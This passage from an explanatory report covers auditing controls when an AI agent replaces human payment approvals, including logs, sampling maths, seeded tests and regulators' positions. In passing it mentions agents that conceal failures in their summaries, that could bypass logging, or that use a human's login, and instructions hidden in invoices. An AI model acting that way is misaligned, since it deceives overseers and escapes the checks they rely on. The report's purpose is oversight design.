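The company can make its sign-offs more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This makes reviewers less likely to copy the agent and gives an auditor a record to examine. To approve a new account number, reviewers could type in the last four digits that the supplier gave them by phone. A reviewer who never made the call would have to invent the digits or copy them from the request, which is harder to excuse than carelessly clicking "approve".

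### Why software needs fewer tests

A person may check more carefully on some days than on others, so an auditor has to test their work throughout the period. A program that stops payments above £10,000 does the same thing every time, provided nobody alters it. The auditor can therefore test each kind of case once or twice, such as a payment just below the limit and one just above it, and then concentrate on who can change the program.

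In later years the auditor may not need to repeat those tests. AS 2201 allows "benchmarking", in which the auditor tests an automated control once and relies on that result the next year. The company's controls over access, program changes and computer operations must still work, and the auditor must verify that the program hasn't changed. The auditor must also consider the data and settings the program uses. AS 2201 gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts, which stops working when negative ones appear. Citigroup's trading screen had a similar weakness, because a missing price made the order's total negative.

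This reasoning is much weaker for an agent. It may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, and instructions hidden in an invoice can change its behaviour without anyone changing the program. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) calls such systems "probabilistic, not deterministic" and warns that models, prompts and data change frequently. That guidance comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). AS 2201 cites COSO's framework as a suitable standard for judging a company's controls.

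According to AS 2201, benchmarking is especially effective for bought software when the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code, because the program is then unlikely to change. Customers can't modify a vendor's hosted AI model either, but the vendor can change it, perhaps overnight.

An auditor can still use benchmarking for the ordinary software around the agent, such as the payment limit and the program that compares hashes. For the agent's own decisions, the company needs evidence from the whole period. If the agent replaces a human checker, FDA's old question also applies: does the agent look for the same things, at least as accurately as the person did?

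### Limits, logs and control of the rules

**Enforced limits** can prove that certain things didn't happen. If the payment system refuses any batch above £60,000, no larger batch went out, provided the limit covered every payment route and was on all year. The auditor should try to send a larger batch through a test copy of the system, because a limit can exist without stopping anything, as one did at Knight Capital. Even a working limit doesn't show that the payments it allowed were correct.

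For actions that people don't approve individually, the auditor needs a reliable record of what the agent did. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash to the auditor or another outsider every day. The auditor can then tell whether anyone has rewritten the earlier entries.

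The log doesn't prove that its entries were true or complete when the system wrote them. If the agent found a way to pay a supplier without going through the logging software, the log would still look complete. The auditor can test for this by checking that every payment on the bank statement has a log entry. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, since agents sometimes conceal failures.

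The log should also show who acted. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail, as happened at Bashi AI when agents used the technical lead's login.

**Independent ownership of the rules** is a separate safeguard. Emett recommends that people who can configure an AI system should not also approve its output. In this company, neither the clerk who launches the agent nor the two payment reviewers should be able to change the £10,000 limit. The auditor can check which accounts have permission to change it, to confirm that nobody who wants a payment to go through can loosen the rule without persuading someone else to help.

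The auditor also needs the history of the settings, because a snapshot would miss a brief change like the ten-second one at Bashi AI.

**Change control** extends that history to the agent itself. For every day of the year, the company should be able to show which model, instructions, tools and tier rules were in use, who approved each change, and how staff tested it. These records prove which setup the company used, but not that the agent performed well. They also become unreliable if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone.

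A company can detect a silent change by testing the agent every night on the same 200 old invoices, for which it knows the correct answers, in a copy of the system that can't make payments. A sudden drop in the agent's score would suggest that something has changed. In an example from Emett, a legal team's quarterly monitoring found that a vendor's update had made its document scanning less accurate, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But the company needs to test more often than that, because with quarterly checks it could use a faulty version for nearly three months before finding out.

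### What a clean sample rules out

Someone at the company checks 300 of the 4,600 automatic actions each day. If all 300 are fine, how many of the rest could be bad?

Let p be the share of actions that are bad. The chance that a random sample of n actions contains no bad ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of 299 is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, just under 5%. An auditor who finds no bad actions in the sample can therefore rule out a bad rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. A sample of 298 is slightly too small, because the chance is then just above 5%.

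If a sample of n items contains no bad ones, the bad rate p is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. To see why, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean items in a row | Bad rate is below | Possible bad actions per day, out of 4,600 | Time needed at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
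| 25 | 11.3% | 519 | Under an hour |
| 60 | 4.9% | 224 | 1 hour |
| 299 | 1.0% | 46 | 1 day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.46 | 100 days |

If exactly one item in the sample is bad, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need around 475 items to rule out a rate of 1%.

The calculation assumes that software chooses the sample at random, that the agent can't influence the choice, and that the examiner recognises every bad action. The last assumption is optimistic when the examiner spends one minute on each action. If the examiner misses 30% of bad actions, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out only a bad-action rate above about 1.4%.

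It also assumes that the bad rate stays the same. A hundred clean days before a model update are weak evidence about the day after it, so the company should restart the count after any important change.

### Why samples miss catastrophes

A low average rate of bad actions is little reassurance if a single one can ruin the company. At 300 actions a day, one clean day is consistent with up to about 46 bad actions. After 100 clean days, the highest possible rate is a hundredth of that, but there have been a hundred times as many actions, so there could still be about 46 bad ones in total. One of them could be the deletion of the only copy of the company's ledger.

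If the agent takes one such action in a day, the chance that it falls in that day's sample is 300 ÷ 4,600, or 6.5%. Even if it is sampled, the examiner finds it after the ledger has gone.

Examining more actions doesn't solve this. To show that catastrophic actions occur less than once in a million, the company would have to examine about three million actions and find no catastrophic ones. That means examining every automatic action for 652 days, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute each. The result still wouldn't cover an attack that nobody tried during those days.

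For this kind of harm, the auditor needs evidence that the action is impossible or that the company can recover from it. The company could show that the agent has no permission to delete the ledger, and that staff have recently restored a full copy from a backup the agent can't reach. These two tests would be much stronger evidence that the ledger is safe from deletion or can be recovered than a record of three million actions without a problem.

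### Planting errors for the reviewers

Sampling shows how well the agent behaves. To find out whether the two reviewers would stop a bad payment, the company needs seeded tests.

Airport security provides a regulated precedent. Software on an X-ray machine can project a false image of a weapon onto a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that the image was a test. Security managers can therefore measure how often screeners catch weapons, even in a month when no passenger brings one.

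Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call canaries, to test people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, move to other work or get more training. They argue for these measures but don't test them. However, Anthropic's swapped-prompt study shows that an organisation can safely run a seeded test on agent approvals.

The payments company could plant one bad item a day as a test. For example, it could change a supplier's account number in one line of a batch while the invoice on screen still shows the correct number. The payment system must block that version even if both reviewers approve it. The reviewers then have to review the genuine batch, because its hash won't match the test version's. This takes about ten person-minutes a day.

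Suppose a reviewer has caught 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%, after 60 working days. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 88%. An auditor would learn much more from this rough estimate than from 60 signatures. If the reviewer had caught all 60, the same 3/n rule would put their miss rate below about 5%.

The company should record each reviewer's decision before either sees the other's, so that it can estimate how much protection the second reviewer adds. Suppose each misses 12 of the 60 errors, and both miss the same seven. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only two or three (60 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4). Seven joint misses correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 in the joint-miss formula.

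The results depend on what the company plants. If every test is an obviously wrong account number, reviewers will get good at finding those and may still miss an inflated invoice. Somebody outside the payments team should design the tests and base them on frauds and errors that companies have suffered.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that such measures are also workplace surveillance. If the company uses missed tests to decide pay or dismissals, reviewers may start to warn each other about the tests, or refuse any unusual payment to protect their scores. The company should therefore also count how many good payments each reviewer refuses.

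### What audit bodies have said about agents

The PCAOB has no standard written for AI agents. Its recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis explicitly don't cover AI, according to an overview by CalCPA, California's accounting society. The PCAOB has asked for public comments on how to update its standards and is setting up a process for auditors to ask it new questions about AI.

PCAOB inspectors have criticised audit firms for using AI to find unusual accounting entries without recording how they calibrated it or dealt with false alarms. CalCPA notes that the missing records are a deficiency even if the AI was right. Those findings concern the auditors' own tools, but a company that uses an AI agent should probably expect its auditors to ask for similar records.

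The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accountants' body, published a practice aid in October 2026. It advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI for its financial reporting, and discusses how AI differs from standard automation when auditors assess risk (reported by Bacudo, 2026, in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

The SEC is also relying on existing principles for now. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, one of its deputy chief accountants, said that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive rules. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that Dusza considered frameworks such as COSO's helpful, and asked whether managers know which AI their service providers use and what assurance they get about it. On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that managers can't shift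 responsibility for their internal controls to a technology vendor, according to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026).

A vendor's reports and certifications may not help much either. Companies often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines the service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not cover the risks of agents, and that AI certifications generally don't address the specific risks to a customer's financial reporting.

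COSO's guidance is the most specific about replacing approvals. In one example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. People review the rest. These automatic postings need no individual approval, but several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of postings is then checked for accuracy. A wrong posting is usually easier to reverse than a payment, though, so the example doesn't settle what a payments agent may do without approval.

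According to Emett, a company also needs stronger evidence when it relies on AI, meaning that managers use the AI's output as part of the proof that a control works. For example, if an AI system matches entries to documents, the company is relying on it when a manager approves the entries using only that output, but not when the manager repeats the matching for at least a sample and documents the review. A company that relies on AI must keep a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

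By this definition, a company still needs evidence about the AI even when a second person signs. If both reviewers approve a payment because the agent reports that the invoice matches, both approvals depend on that report being correct.

The guidance also suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models. An auditor should ask how independent they are, since different models often make the same mistakes. In a commentary on COSO's guidance, KPMG (2026) says companies will also have to validate confidence scores, dashboards and logs before using them as evidence.

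The Institute of Internal Auditors and the AICPA are two of COSO's five sponsors. *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), an article in the institute's magazine, describes COSO's guidance on generative AI as a practical roadmap. NIST still lists its controls for single and multiple AI agents as planned work.

Some accounting firms are already moving towards COSO's position. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (internal control over financial reporting) distinguishes two arrangements. If people approve the AI's output, the evidence is a sign-off, a repeat of the work or other documented support for each item or sample reviewed. If agents handle high-volume, structured work and people step in only for exceptions, the evidence includes logs of those exceptions. Crowe would keep human approval for work that needs a lot of judgement.

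| Evidence | What standards or guidance support | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | AS 2201 accepts automated controls, and COSO describes automatic posting within a tested threshold | That limits are enough for an agent that makes payments |
| Control of rules and changes | COSO recommends approval by several people for changes to thresholds | That this can replace two approvals of each payment |
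| Logs | COSO recommends full audit trails for automatic postings | That chained hashes would satisfy an auditor |
| Samples | COSO recommends human review of samples | That 300 actions a day, or any other number, is enough |
| Seeded tests | Mitchell and colleagues propose them for overseers of agents | That an auditor would accept a measured catch rate as proof that a review works |

The inferences are reasonable, but a company should agree with its auditor on the evidence before it removes any approvals. If it waits until the end of the year, it can't create logs or run seeded tests for the months that have passed.

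### When a rule names two people

AS 2201 doesn't require two people to approve a payment. It says that a small company may have too few accounting staff to separate duties and may use alternative controls. The auditor is then supposed to evaluate whether those controls work. A company can apply the same reasoning to its agent, although the standard doesn't cover agents.

**If a law requires two people, no amount of evidence that a system is reliable can replace either of them.** Once the EU's rule on biometric identification applies, two people must verify each match, even if the software has a perfect record and the stadium has tested its staff every day. Removing one person would require a change in the law or a formal exception. Similarly, drug manufacturers may let a machine perform a step with one person checking it because FDA's regulations allow it, not because an auditor was satisfied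 with the machine.

Under AS 2201, a compensating control makes up for a weakness elsewhere and must be precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. If a company skips a required second approval but reconciles every payment with the bank the next morning, the auditor may decide that the weakness is less serious for the accounts, but the company has still broken the rule requiring that approval.

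A company has more freedom with its own policies. Under NIST's AC-3(2), each organisation lists the actions that need two people, so a company can remove an action from its list if no other rule requires two people for it. But it has to do that before the agent takes the action alone. If the policy still requires two approvals for every payment and the agent has been paying small invoices alone since March, the auditor will find that the control hasn't worked as designed since then. A contract is harder to change because the other party, such as a bank that requires two signatories on an account, has to agree too.
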